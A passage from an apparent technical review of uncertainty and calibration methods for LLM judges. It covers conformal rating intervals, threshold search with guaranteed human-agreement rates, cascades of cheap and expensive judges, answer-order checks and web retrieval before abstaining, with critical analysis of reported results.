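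Combining judges has not clearly improved the intervals. In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) used the same three judges and nine methods as Sheng and colleagues. Liu's method averages the ends of the judges' intervals, giving more weight to judges that tend to agree with the others. It then measures how far human scores fall outside the merged intervals on a separate 10% of the data and moves both ends by the amount needed for the intervals to contain 90% of the scores.

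The merged results are close to the average of the three judges' results. For coherence with R2CCP, the merged width was 2.44, compared with 2.30 for the best single judge. With one of the weaker methods, conformal coverage on CosmosQA was only 54%. The second calibration should have prevented this however bad the original intervals were, so the reported figures don't support the theorem's guarantee in practice.

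Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, also tried combining three judges that rated answers to questions about images. The ranges had an average width of 3.14 when they used all three judges' probabilities and 2.85 when they used the best judge alone.

### Single ratings, averages and hard items

In that image study, each of the 5,717 answers had a single human rating. With LLaVA-Critic, a model built for judging, 68.8% of the adjusted intervals covered more than three quarters of the scale. Before adjustment, the average width was 3.05, compared with 0.68 on Polaris, a dataset of image captions whose scores are averaged over at least three people.

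Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the task and the quality of the labels. Averaging alone can't explain it. If raters' deviations are independent, the average of three ratings varies 0.58 times as much as a single rating, so averaging would reduce a width of 3.05 only to about 1.8. LLaVA-Critic's ratings also correlated much more strongly with the human scores for captions (0.91) than for the other dataset (0.40).

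An interval calibrated on averaged ratings also doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. In Sheng and colleagues' study, each summary's human score was the average of three ratings. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3, so a narrow interval around 3 would be correct for both summaries. Calibrating on individual ratings, as in the Monte Carlo method, avoids this problem but gives wider intervals.

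Another limitation is that conformal coverage holds only on average across items. If a fifth of the items are hard, a method could reach 90% coverage by covering every easy item and half of the hard ones. In the image study, conformal coverage after adjustment was 98% overall but 89% for the worst answers, which people had rated 1. The intervals were least reliable for these answers because LLaVA-Critic overrated them by 1.73 points on average.

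Operators can partly correct for this by calibrating separately on groups of items identified in advance. Kumar and colleagues divided their 14 datasets into easy, medium and hard groups. Separate cut-offs reduced the average width in the easy group from 3.55 to 2.96. In the hard group, they increased it from 3.63 to 3.78 and raised conformal coverage from 96.7% to 98.2%. Each group needs its own calibration items, and the guarantee still holds only on average within the group.

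### Turning width into an escalation rule

Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting the judge's rating when the set has at most two ratings and considering human annotation when it has all five. This works only if the size of the set depends on how hard the item is to judge, and in their method it mostly doesn't. They scored calibration items by the distance between the judge's rating and the human one, which gives every item the same cut-off. If the cut-off is 2, a judge's rating of 3 always gives the full set from 1 to 5, while a rating of 5 always gives 3, 4 and 5. The rule would send every summary rated 3 to a person, even if it was easy to judge.

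Across their four judges and four criteria, wider sets were associated with larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Within a single criterion, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34. The widths were therefore more useful for finding criteria that the judges handled badly than for choosing which summaries to escalate. Scores based on the judge's probabilities, as in the example with nine summaries, let the width vary between items.

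The decision to escalate an item should also depend on what the rating is for. Suppose a website publishes summaries that a person would rate 3 or higher. A set of 3, 4 and 5 is wide, but every rating in it leads to publication, so no review is needed. A set of 2 and 3 is narrower but needs review, because only the 3 leads to publication. The operator can escalate exactly the items whose sets include both passing and failing ratings.

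With a 90% guarantee, this rule automatically makes a wrong decision on at most 10% of all items, because a decision can be wrong only if the human rating is outside the set. The error rate among the automatic decisions, called the selective risk, can be higher. If the pipeline escalates 600 of 1,000 items, all 100 permitted errors could be among the remaining 400, making the selective risk 25%. Limiting selective risk requires a different calibration, such as the one Jung and colleagues use for agreement with human preferences.

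A wide interval can also be handled without escalating to a person. In the image study, LLaVA-Critic's ratings of answers about charts correlated with human ratings at 0.51, the highest of the 14 datasets, but the intervals had an average width of 3.08. Kumar and colleagues recommend asking for comparisons between answers in such cases, since a judge may be able to identify the better of two answers even when it can't reliably score either one.

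A wide set of ratings can mean that experts disagree or that the grader doesn't know what they would say. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) instead constructs a range of possible vote distributions. This range can be narrow around an even split when experts disagree, and wide when the grader doesn't know how they would vote.

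## Trust or Escalate, a judge with a guaranteed rate of human agreement

Jung and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found a way to guarantee a limit on selective risk for LLM judges that compare two answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the ratings a judge does give. The operator chooses a target rate of agreement with people, such as 90%, and the method searches over confidence thresholds to find one that achieves it.

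If $\alpha$ is the rate of disagreement that the operator will accept, the aim is

$$
P\bigl(f(x) = y_{\text{human}} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha .
$$

The threshold $\lambda$ comes from a calibration set, so an unlucky set could produce a bad threshold. A second number, $\delta$, limits the chance of that. Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1, so the guarantee may fail for up to one calibration set in ten. Their calibration sets mostly had 500 human-labelled pairs.

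### Testing thresholds from the top down

Suppose the limit is 10% and, at some threshold, the judge accepts 100 calibration pairs and disagrees with people on 5 of them. The observed rate is 5%, but a judge with a true rate above 10% could have been lucky. The method therefore computes an upper bound. With $n$ accepted pairs and $k$ disagreements, this is the highest true rate at which a result this good would still have a chance of at least $\delta$:

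$$
\hat R^{+} = \sup\bigl\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\bigr\} .
$$

With 5 disagreements in 100 accepted pairs, the bound is 9.1% and the threshold passes, but with 6 the bound is 10.3% and the threshold fails. A very strict threshold can also fail because it accepts too few pairs. Even with no disagreements, the judge must accept at least 22 pairs for the bound to fall below 10%, so the search has to start at a threshold that accepts at least that many.

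An operator who tests a hundred thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes might well pick one that passed by luck. The standard remedy, Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of tests. With a hundred tests, a threshold that accepts 100 pairs would then pass only if it had at most one disagreement.

Jung and colleagues instead use fixed-sequence testing. They start with a strict threshold, lower it step by step until a test fails, and keep the last threshold that passed. Each test can use the full $\delta$ because the search can end on a bad threshold, meaning one whose true disagreement rate is above the limit, only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes its test. The chance of that is at most 10%, however many thresholds come after it.

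This argument works for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure lowers coverage, because disagreements with humans among the judge's most confident ratings stop the search early.

### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues' own measure of confidence, Simulated Annotators, imitates a panel of raters. They take five raters and, for each one, write a prompt containing five pairs with the labels that rater gave. The judge then predicts which answer in a new pair that rater would prefer. The confidence is the average probability of the more popular answer:

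$$
c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \text{examples from rater } j) .
$$

If the five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.72, the average. When a dataset has only one label per item, each prompt uses different example pairs with their labels.

The table shows results for GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023, on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers to general instructions:

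| Source of the confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen label | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Number the judge states | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Five prompts, random labels on the examples | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 |
| Five prompts, individual raters' labels | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Random labels contain no information about anyone's preferences, yet they account for 85% of the reduction in calibration error on AlpacaEval. Most of the gain there therefore came from averaging over several prompts with different examples. Real preferences mattered more on the TL;DR summaries, where random labels cut the calibration error from 0.196 to 0.079 and individual raters' labels cut it to 0.039. AUROC rose from 0.731 to only 0.734 with random labels, but reached 0.755 with real ones.

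Weaker judges gained even more. On AlpacaEval, the calibration error of GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 0.293 to 0.058 and that of Mistral-7B from 0.374 to 0.075. More elaborate methods did worse. Having Mistral-7B write out its reasoning twenty times and measuring how much the meaning varied gave an AUROC of 0.572, compared with 0.632 for Simulated Annotators.

### From cheap judges to expensive ones

A weak judge can still handle the easy items if its confidence is low when it is wrong. Jung and colleagues use a cascade of three judges, starting with Mistral-7B, followed by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each item goes to the cheapest judge first and moves to the next if that judge's confidence is below its threshold. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also below its threshold, the cascade abstains.

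Each judge needs its own threshold, tested only on the calibration items on which the earlier judges abstained. $\delta$ is split equally among the three tests, so each uses 0.033 instead of 0.1, and a threshold that accepts 100 pairs must have at most four disagreements to pass under a 10% limit. The chance that any of the three thresholds has a true disagreement rate above the limit is then at most 10%. If all three rates are within the limit, the cascade's rate is too, because it is a weighted average of them.

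Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits into calibration and test items:

| Method | TL;DR, 90% target: coverage | Runs meeting the target | Chatbot Arena, 85% target: coverage | Runs meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold from the observed disagreement rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
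| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Chatbot Arena contains real conversations in which users chose between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the users 77.8% of the time without abstaining. In the cascade, GPT-4-turbo supplied only 17.5% of the ratings on Chatbot Arena and 43.5% on TL;DR. Choosing a threshold from the observed agreement rate alone succeeds about half the time, as expected when no allowance is made for chance.

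The uncalibrated threshold probably did even worse on TL;DR than the table suggests. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on at most 79% of the TL;DR pairs in the calibration experiments. At 89.6% coverage, agreement could then reach only 88%, even if every rejected rating was wrong, so the threshold should almost never have met a 90% target.

More seriously, the cascade's average agreement on Chatbot Arena was 85.8%, which is closer to the target than the test should allow. At 63% coverage, the judges accept about 316 of the 500 calibration pairs. Even a single test at $\delta = 0.1$ would permit at most 38 disagreements among them, so agreement must be at least 88%, and splitting $\delta$ between three judges makes the requirement stricter. Agreement on the test pairs should average about the same as on the calibration pairs. The published runs may therefore have used a looser search than the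 theorem's, so an operator should check the agreement rate on fresh human labels.

The cascade's cost depends on how many annotators the operator simulates. On Chatbot Arena, it cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every item with five simulated annotators, and 0.66 times as much with one. Coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. With one simulated annotator there is no disagreement to measure, so this version is just a judge with five examples in its prompt. At a target of 80% human agreement, a cascade without GPT-4-turbo covered 68.3% of items for about an eighth of the cost of GPT-4-turbo.

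Cascades still work with much stronger models. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) combined JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only label probabilities, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They fixed the threshold in advance and tested the cascade on 1,610 pairs. It sent 31% of them to GPT-6 and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone. It was right on 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, which was possible because the two judges made different mistakes. This cascade never abstains, since GPT-6's answer is final, and its threshold is set to match GPT-6's accuracy rather than to reach a chosen rate of agreement.

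Li and colleagues also found that allowing for sampling error was worth the extra escalations. They compared choosing a threshold by the observed loss in accuracy with choosing it by a pessimistic estimate of that loss. With about 100 labels, using the pessimistic estimate reduced the chance of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

### Which items the cascade refused

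A judge might abstain for a superficial reason, such as two answers looking alike. To check this, Jung and colleagues had three to five people label each of 600 pairs from Chatbot Arena. They set the target to 90% and compared the pairs that the cascade rated with the ones it refused. On average, 90.2% of people chose the majority answer on the rated pairs and 81.5% on the refused ones. The answers within a pair were about as similar in length and wording in both groups.

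So abstention did track human disagreement, but loosely. Small panels make agreement look higher than it is, because some answer always comes out ahead. If everyone had voted by tossing a coin, the average majority share would have been 75% with three raters and 69% with five. The refused pairs had a share of 81.5%, which is about what one would see if 75% to 80% of a large pool preferred the same answer, depending on the panel size. Many refused pairs must therefore have had a clear favourite that the judges could not identify with enough confidence, and a stronger judge might help with those.

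Two of the published examples go against the average. In one, the cascade abstained from comparing two summaries of a post asking whether to forget an ex-boyfriend's drunken confession, although 75% of raters preferred the same summary. In the other, which involved an 18-year-old's post about a first credit card, Mistral-7B, the weakest judge, was confident enough to choose a summary that only 60% of raters preferred.

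### The limits of the guarantee

The credit card rating counts as a success under the guarantee because the target is the majority label, and the majority agreed with Mistral-7B. Each pair in Chatbot Arena has only one vote, so the target is that user's choice, and the same agreement rate is harder to reach.

Like conformal coverage, the guarantee holds only on average, in this case over the rated items. An operator who wants 90% agreement on medical questions needs a separate threshold for them, and enough labelled medical questions to test it.

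Finally, the calibration items must come from the same source as the new ones. Developers often have human labels for older chatbots but want to judge new ones, so Jung and colleagues tested a split of Chatbot Arena in which no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and test items. At an 85% target, 91.0% of runs still succeeded, and coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the ordinary experiment. Results were similar at targets of 80% and 90%. This is good evidence that a threshold can still work for new chatbots, although the users, the website and the kinds of question stayed the same in this test.

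Changing the task is riskier. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied thirteen judges on eight tasks, including arithmetic, coding and summarization. They fitted corrections to the judges' confidence on one task and applied them to another. A standard correction did harm in 34% of these transfers. A simpler one fitted to 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%. Most of the judges were small open models, and automatic rules decided which answers were correct, so the exact rates may not hold for human preferences. But a threshold depends on the same link between confidence and correctness, so it could fail in the same way.

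Afrin and Shihab also proved that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled items alone. Two tasks could have identical texts and confidence scores but different correct answers, and no method could distinguish them without labels.

Mixing tasks in one calibration set can hide the problem. Li and colleagues set the threshold for one of their cascades using 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard pairs with one objectively correct answer. On other JudgeBench pairs, the cascade was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than its stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the easier benchmark that supplied the rest of the calibration pairs, it did slightly better than that judge.

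### Training a network to rank the judge's ratings

A threshold search gets the most coverage when the ratings that match people's preferences have higher confidence than the ones that don't. Simulated Annotators doesn't always achieve this. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (ICML 2026), Jin, Tao and colleagues found that with Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, a stricter threshold sometimes lowered agreement with people. They trained a small neural network to order the ratings by confidence more accurately.

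The network's inputs are the judge's probabilities for the same pair under many prompts. Each prompt contains one to five examples from a single simulated annotator, and the method uses every possible selection. Five annotators with five examples each give 155 prompts, compared with five for Simulated Annotators, so the inputs could be expensive to collect.

For training, Jin and colleagues match an item on which the judge agreed with people, $x_i$, with one on which it disagreed, $x_j$. The network makes an error on this match if

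$$
C(x_i) < C(x_j) + \gamma ,
$$

where $C$ is its confidence and $\gamma$ is a margin. Suppose the confidences are 0.80 and 0.75. The order is right, but with a margin of 0.1 the match still counts as an error, and training pushes the two further apart.

The margin makes the order more likely to hold on new items. Jin and colleagues proved that the expected share of new matches ranked in the wrong order is at most the error rate on the training matches plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks as the margin or the number of training matches grows. A wide margin reduces the penalty but is harder to satisfy, especially when the human labels are noisy. No single margin suits every dataset, so the method adjusts it throughout training to minimize the sum of the ranking loss and a simplified form of the penalty.

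With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the AUROC averaged over four datasets was 0.66 for Simulated Annotators, 0.68 for a network trained without the margin and 0.73 for the full method. A baseline that used one randomly chosen annotator's examples also reached 0.66, so imitating several different people added little, as in the earlier result with random labels.

Jin and colleagues then used the learned confidence in a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, with a target of 85% agreement and $\delta = 0.1$:

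| Dataset | Simulated Annotators: coverage | Runs meeting the target | Learned confidence: coverage | Runs meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The learned confidence improved coverage and success on every dataset. But on two of the four, both methods fell well short of the guaranteed 90%. In a second cascade that started with Mistral-7B, both methods missed it on all four datasets.

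Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. Even when confidence is badly ordered, fixed-sequence testing keeps the chance of choosing a threshold that misses the target at or below $\delta$, and coverage falls instead. Yet when they used the judge's plain probabilities on HH-RLHF, the cascade rated 58.6% of items and met the target in none of 1,000 runs. A correct search on randomly split data would almost never produce that result. Either the implementation departed from the procedure or the calibration and test items differed in some way, and better confidence estimates would only partly make up for either problem.

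The network also needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset. An operator with that many labels could add them to the calibration set instead, so that the search could accept less certain ratings and still pass. If the judge accepts a fifth of the items, a 10% limit allows 5 disagreements among the 100 accepted from a calibration set of 500 (5%), and 59 among the 700 accepted from a set of 3,500 (8.4%). Jin and colleagues didn't compare the two uses.

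Developers with access to the judge's internal activity can estimate its confidence with less computation. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on this activity. The probes were better calibrated than the judge's stated confidence or estimates from repeated answers, and they used about a tenth of the computation.

### How overconfident judges are

The judges in Jung and colleagues' study overestimated how often people would agree with them. This could be partly because people's preferences are hard to predict, even for a judge that understands both answers. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoided this problem by testing fourteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on the 350 answer pairs in JudgeBench. Each pair has one correct answer and one that is subtly wrong, so an overconfident judge is overestimating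 its ability to tell which answer is correct.

They measured confidence in three ways: the number the judge stated, the share of ten repeated answers that were the same, and the probability of the chosen answer. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.39 with stated confidence, 0.47 with repeated answers and 0.45 with answer probability. Repeating the question increased the error because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. The best reasoning models did much better. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was right 77% of the time when it stated its confidence, with a calibration error of 0.12, which fell to 0.07 with either of the other measures.

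The figures for the weakest models are less trustworthy. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20%, while guessing between two answers would give 50%. The scoring may have counted other problems, such as invalidly formatted answers, as errors along with wrong choices, which would also inflate the calibration error.

Tian and colleagues reduced overconfidence by giving one model the verdicts and explanations of the others and asking it to decide. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and calibration error fell from 0.12 to 0.06. Simple voting provided much of the benefit, reaching 80% to 82% accuracy. GPT-4o did not improve when given the other models' explanations.

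Newer judges make far fewer mistakes on the same benchmark, but they are still confident in some of them. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was right on 93% of the JudgeBench pairs. It had a confidence of at least 0.9 in a quarter of its errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 68% of its own. A threshold of 0.9 would accept all of these errors.

Prompting can improve a judge's calibration. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, told judges that they had "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and asked them to argue both sides before answering. The prompt reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 0.091 to 0.033 when it checked whether texts were faithful to their sources. Across ten models, the warning about overconfidence accounted for nearly all of the improvement. These judges rated one text at a time, so the effect on comparisons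 is unknown.

Improving a judge's stated confidence is useful because the probabilities behind its answers, which Simulated Annotators averages, are becoming harder to get. Hsiao notes that Claude models have never provided them and that Gemini models stopped doing so with version 3.0 Pro. An operator could count the simulated annotators' votes instead, but five votes between two answers allow only three levels of confidence (0.6, 0.8 and 1), so the search has very few thresholds to choose from.

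On some tasks, no confidence threshold would help. Li and colleagues asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether 200 general chatbot responses contained made-up information, without giving them reference material. The judges matched the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498 for detecting its errors, so raising the threshold would have removed right and wrong ratings at about the same rate.

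## Checking an uncertain verdict again before abstaining

A confidence threshold can only keep or discard a verdict. Before discarding one, an operator can get more information by showing the judge the two answers in the opposite order, letting it search the web, or paying for a stronger judge.

### Showing the answers in both orders

The order of two answers can change an LLM judge's verdict. When Li and colleagues showed 350 JudgeBench pairs to GPT-4.1 mini in both orders, it chose whichever answer came first on 83 of them and whichever came second on 16.

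*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) builds this check into a measure of uncertainty. The judge sees every pair of answers twice, once in each order. It gives answer A a probability of $p_1$ when A comes first and $p_2$ when A comes second. Averaging the two gives A a probability of $(p_1 + p_2)/2$ and B the rest, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of this averaged distribution.

The score runs from 0, when the judge is certain of the same answer both times, to 0.69, when the average is one half. Three imaginary judges show how it works:

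| Judge | Probability of A when first | Probability of A when second | Average | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Flips | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Undecided | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The judge that flips picks the first answer both times, with a confidence of 0.9 and then 0.8. If the answers were shown in only one order, a threshold of 0.8 would accept its verdict. Averaging the two orders reveals the problem but gives this judge the same score as the undecided one. An operator who wants to know whether the judge has a position bias or finds the answers equally good has to keep both probabilities.

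Averaging helped some judges much more than others. On MT-Bench, it raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.704 to 0.777 with Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 0.741 to 0.744 with Llama-3.1-70B. Jung and colleagues' method, Simulated Annotators, reached 0.600 with Qwen2.5-14B and needed five queries instead of two. That comparison probably understates how well Simulated Annotators can perform, because Badshah and colleagues counted the five simulated votes instead of averaging their probabilities.

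Newer judges flip less often. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 1.5% of RewardBench pairs and 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs. Its confidence was below 0.9 on every flip, so a threshold of 0.9 would have caught them all without a second query. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was 0.9 or more on about half of its flips, and averaging the two orders raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905. An operator can find out whether the second query is worthwhile by reversing a few hundred pairs and checking how confident the judge is when it flips.

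### SCOPE's error budget

SCOPE also sets the threshold. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, which here is another name for selective risk. The rule works like a budget. With a limit of $\alpha$, each correct verdict accepted on the calibration set adds $\alpha$ to the budget, and each wrong one takes away $1-\alpha$. The budget must end at 1 or more, so if the judge accepts $m$ items and gets $k$ of them wrong, the threshold passes when

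$$
k \le \alpha m - 1 .
$$

With a 10% error limit, SCOPE allows up to nine errors in 100 accepted verdicts, while Jung and colleagues' upper bound allows only five. SCOPE uses the most permissive threshold that passes, even if some stricter ones fail.

SCOPE's looser rule gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only the average error rate over many possible calibration sets. Jung and colleagues limit the chance that a calibration set produces a threshold with too high an error rate. Suppose the limit is 10%, and half of all calibration sets lead to an error rate of 8% and the other half to 12%, with the same number of verdicts accepted. The average meets the limit, but an operator has only one calibration set and therefore an even chance of exceeding it.

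Even the guarantee about the average doesn't always hold. The proof assumes that the calibration items and a new item are interchangeable at the chosen threshold, but the method chose that threshold because the calibration items passed there. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of items, however confident it is. No threshold can meet a 10% limit, so the method should always abstain. But there is a 28% chance ($0.88^{10}$) that the ten most confident calibration verdicts are all right. When they are, a threshold passes and the method starts accepting verdicts, 12% of which are wrong.

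In the experiments, the judges' confidence did track correctness, and each calibration set had about 1,000 items. Over 1,000 random splits, the average error rate at a 10% limit was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every test. With averages this close to the limit, many of the individual splits probably exceeded it. The table shows coverage:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
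| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The 98.3% coverage is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen2.5-32B was already right on 89.4% of the RewardBench pairs and had to reject very few to reach 90% accuracy. A stricter error limit greatly reduces coverage on harder data. With a 5% limit, coverage on MT-Bench was 1.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B.

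Badshah and colleagues also tried using the observed error rate to set a threshold on the judge's confidence in a single order. With Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, this method accepted 10.2% of pairs and got 11.6% of those wrong. SCOPE accepted more than twice as many pairs. Its threshold rule is stricter, so the extra coverage probably came from asking the judge about each pair in both orders.

### Searching the web

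*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets a judge look up facts it lacks, which reversing the order of two answers can't supply. The judge reads a question and a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is true or false. If its uncertainty is above a first threshold, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the new uncertainty is above a second threshold, the judge abstains.

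Qwen3-14B had to judge the answer "Steve Carell" to a question about who voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. It first accepted the answer as "a well-documented fact", then rejected it when given search results that named Johnny Depp. The search runs only if the first verdict is uncertain, so it can't correct a verdict that is confident but wrong.

The risk guarantee still holds with a second step if the operator fixes both thresholds in advance. Each item still ends in a correct verdict, a wrong verdict or an abstention, so the operator can count the wrong verdicts from both steps together and apply the same upper bound that Jung and colleagues use for a single judge. This requires no assumption about how the two steps relate.

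In the main experiments, though, Badshah and colleagues searched for the best pair of thresholds. With 1,000 calibration items, there can be up to a million pairs, and some may pass by luck. They also tested a Bonferroni correction, which restores the guarantee with a 5% chance of failure. On two sets of factual questions, with Qwen3-8B as the judge and a 20% error limit, the correction cut coverage from 82% to 5% (NQ-Open) and from 74% to 30% (HotpotQA).

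The uncorrected thresholds kept the average error rate within the limit in every test, but they have no proven guarantee. An operator could get a guarantee more easily by choosing the pair of thresholds on half of the labelled items and testing only that pair on the other half. If the pair accepted 400 items in the second half, it could make up to 66 errors and still pass a 20% limit.

The next table shows coverage at that limit, without the correction. Qwen3-8B was the judge throughout, and two different models wrote the answers it judged:

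| Questions | Qwen3-8B's answers: no search | With search | Llama-3.1-70B's answers: no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 22% | 47% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 27% | 47% |

On NQ-Open, the second step reduced abstentions from 93% to 18% of items for Qwen3-8B's answers, but only from 78% to 53% for the stronger Llama model's. On PopQA, the judge was right about 88% of Qwen3-8B's answers when it had search results, so a system that searched every time could have met the limit without abstaining. The thresholds could only reduce the number of searches there, so full coverage doesn't show that they were good at finding errors.

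One of Badshah and colleagues' controls suggests that much of the extra coverage came from the new prompt, although they attribute it to the evidence. In this control, they ran the second step with the space for search results left empty. On HotpotQA, coverage was 5% with the first step alone, 57% with the second step but no search results, and 74% with real results, so the evidence accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. On TriviaQA, it accounts for about two fifths. One possible explanation is that a judge without search results tends to answer "false", which is often right if the proposed answers are often wrong. Asking the judge whether its first verdict was correct raised coverage on HotpotQA only to 7%.

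Search results can also make a judge less certain. This happened on 14% to 29% of items, depending on the dataset, and most often on HotpotQA, where a question can require facts from several pages. The results also change over time. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA and HotpotQA searches three months later, the old and new results had fewer than half of their pages in common on average. The old thresholds still kept the average error rate within the limit.

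All these error rates depend on how the study decided which answers were correct. A small language model compared each answer with a list of reference answers. When Badshah and colleagues required an exact match instead, coverage on NQ-Open at a 15% limit fell from 56% to zero with Qwen3-14B as the judge, partly because correct answers worded differently counted as wrong.

### Paying for a stronger judge

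Some verdicts require reasoning that a cheap judge can't do, whatever it reads. Li and colleagues' cascade sends such items from JEV to GPT-6 Astra. JEV costs about 4 cents per thousand judgments and typically answers in 0.15 seconds, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6. The two were about equally accurate where the verdict was visible in the text, but not where the judge had to work something out:

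| Task | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of chat answers | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Factual accuracy, with evidence supplied | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Expert knowledge | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Code | 78.8% | 91.7% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4% | 95.9% |

JEV's confidence was usually low on the items it got wrong, so the cascade recovered most of these losses. The savings depended on how hard the items were:

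| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

An earlier version of the study reported that the cascade kept 99.4% of GPT-6's accuracy at 57% of its cost. The later savings look larger because JudgeBench made up more than half of the pairs in the earlier version but only 17% of the 1,610 pairs in the later one. Operators should therefore estimate the cost from their own mix of items.

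The last row is the best test of the method, because Li and colleagues wrote down the procedure before running any model on those pairs. For each set, they used 100 labelled pairs and the pessimistic estimate of lost accuracy to set a threshold. The resulting thresholds were strict, at 0.95 and 0.99. The method saved only a quarter of the cost, but it avoided any loss of accuracy on tasks where JEV alone was 14 points worse than GPT-6.

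The cascade is weaker when a wrong answer looks better than the right one. RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, includes each answer in plain and elaborate styles. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, JEV was right 76.6% of the time and GPT-6 90.1%. JEV was wrong on 7.9% of the pairs it judged with at least 0.9 confidence, compared with 3.0% when the styles matched. A threshold of 0.9 would not send these errors to GPT-6. Raising it to 0.99 would bring the cascade up to GPT-6's accuracy, but GPT-6 would then have to judge 76% of the pairs.

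A second judge also can't correct a mistake it shares with the first. GPT-6 misjudged 15 of the 75 JudgeBench items that JEV got wrong. Cheaper judges may share more of JEV's errors. Li and colleagues cite *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compared JEV with three low-priced language models and found that the three models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

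### When informed people disagree

If swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict, the judge is unstable. A search can supply a fact the judge lacks, and a stronger judge may be able to follow a proof that a weaker one can't. But if half of informed readers prefer answer A and half prefer answer B, the judge may not lack any fact or skill, and checking again won't settle which answer is better.

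SCOPE would abstain on such a pair if the judge's average probability were near one half. If the judge were confident in A in both orders, SCOPE would accept a verdict that half the readers reject. Li and colleagues' cascade would send the pair to GPT-6, at extra cost, and treat its verdict as final.

A search can leave the same kind of question open. One question in the retrieval study is which North African country's flag is just green. The reference answer is Libya, which replaced that flag in 2011. A search can establish the date, but people who know it could still disagree about whether "Libya" should count as correct.

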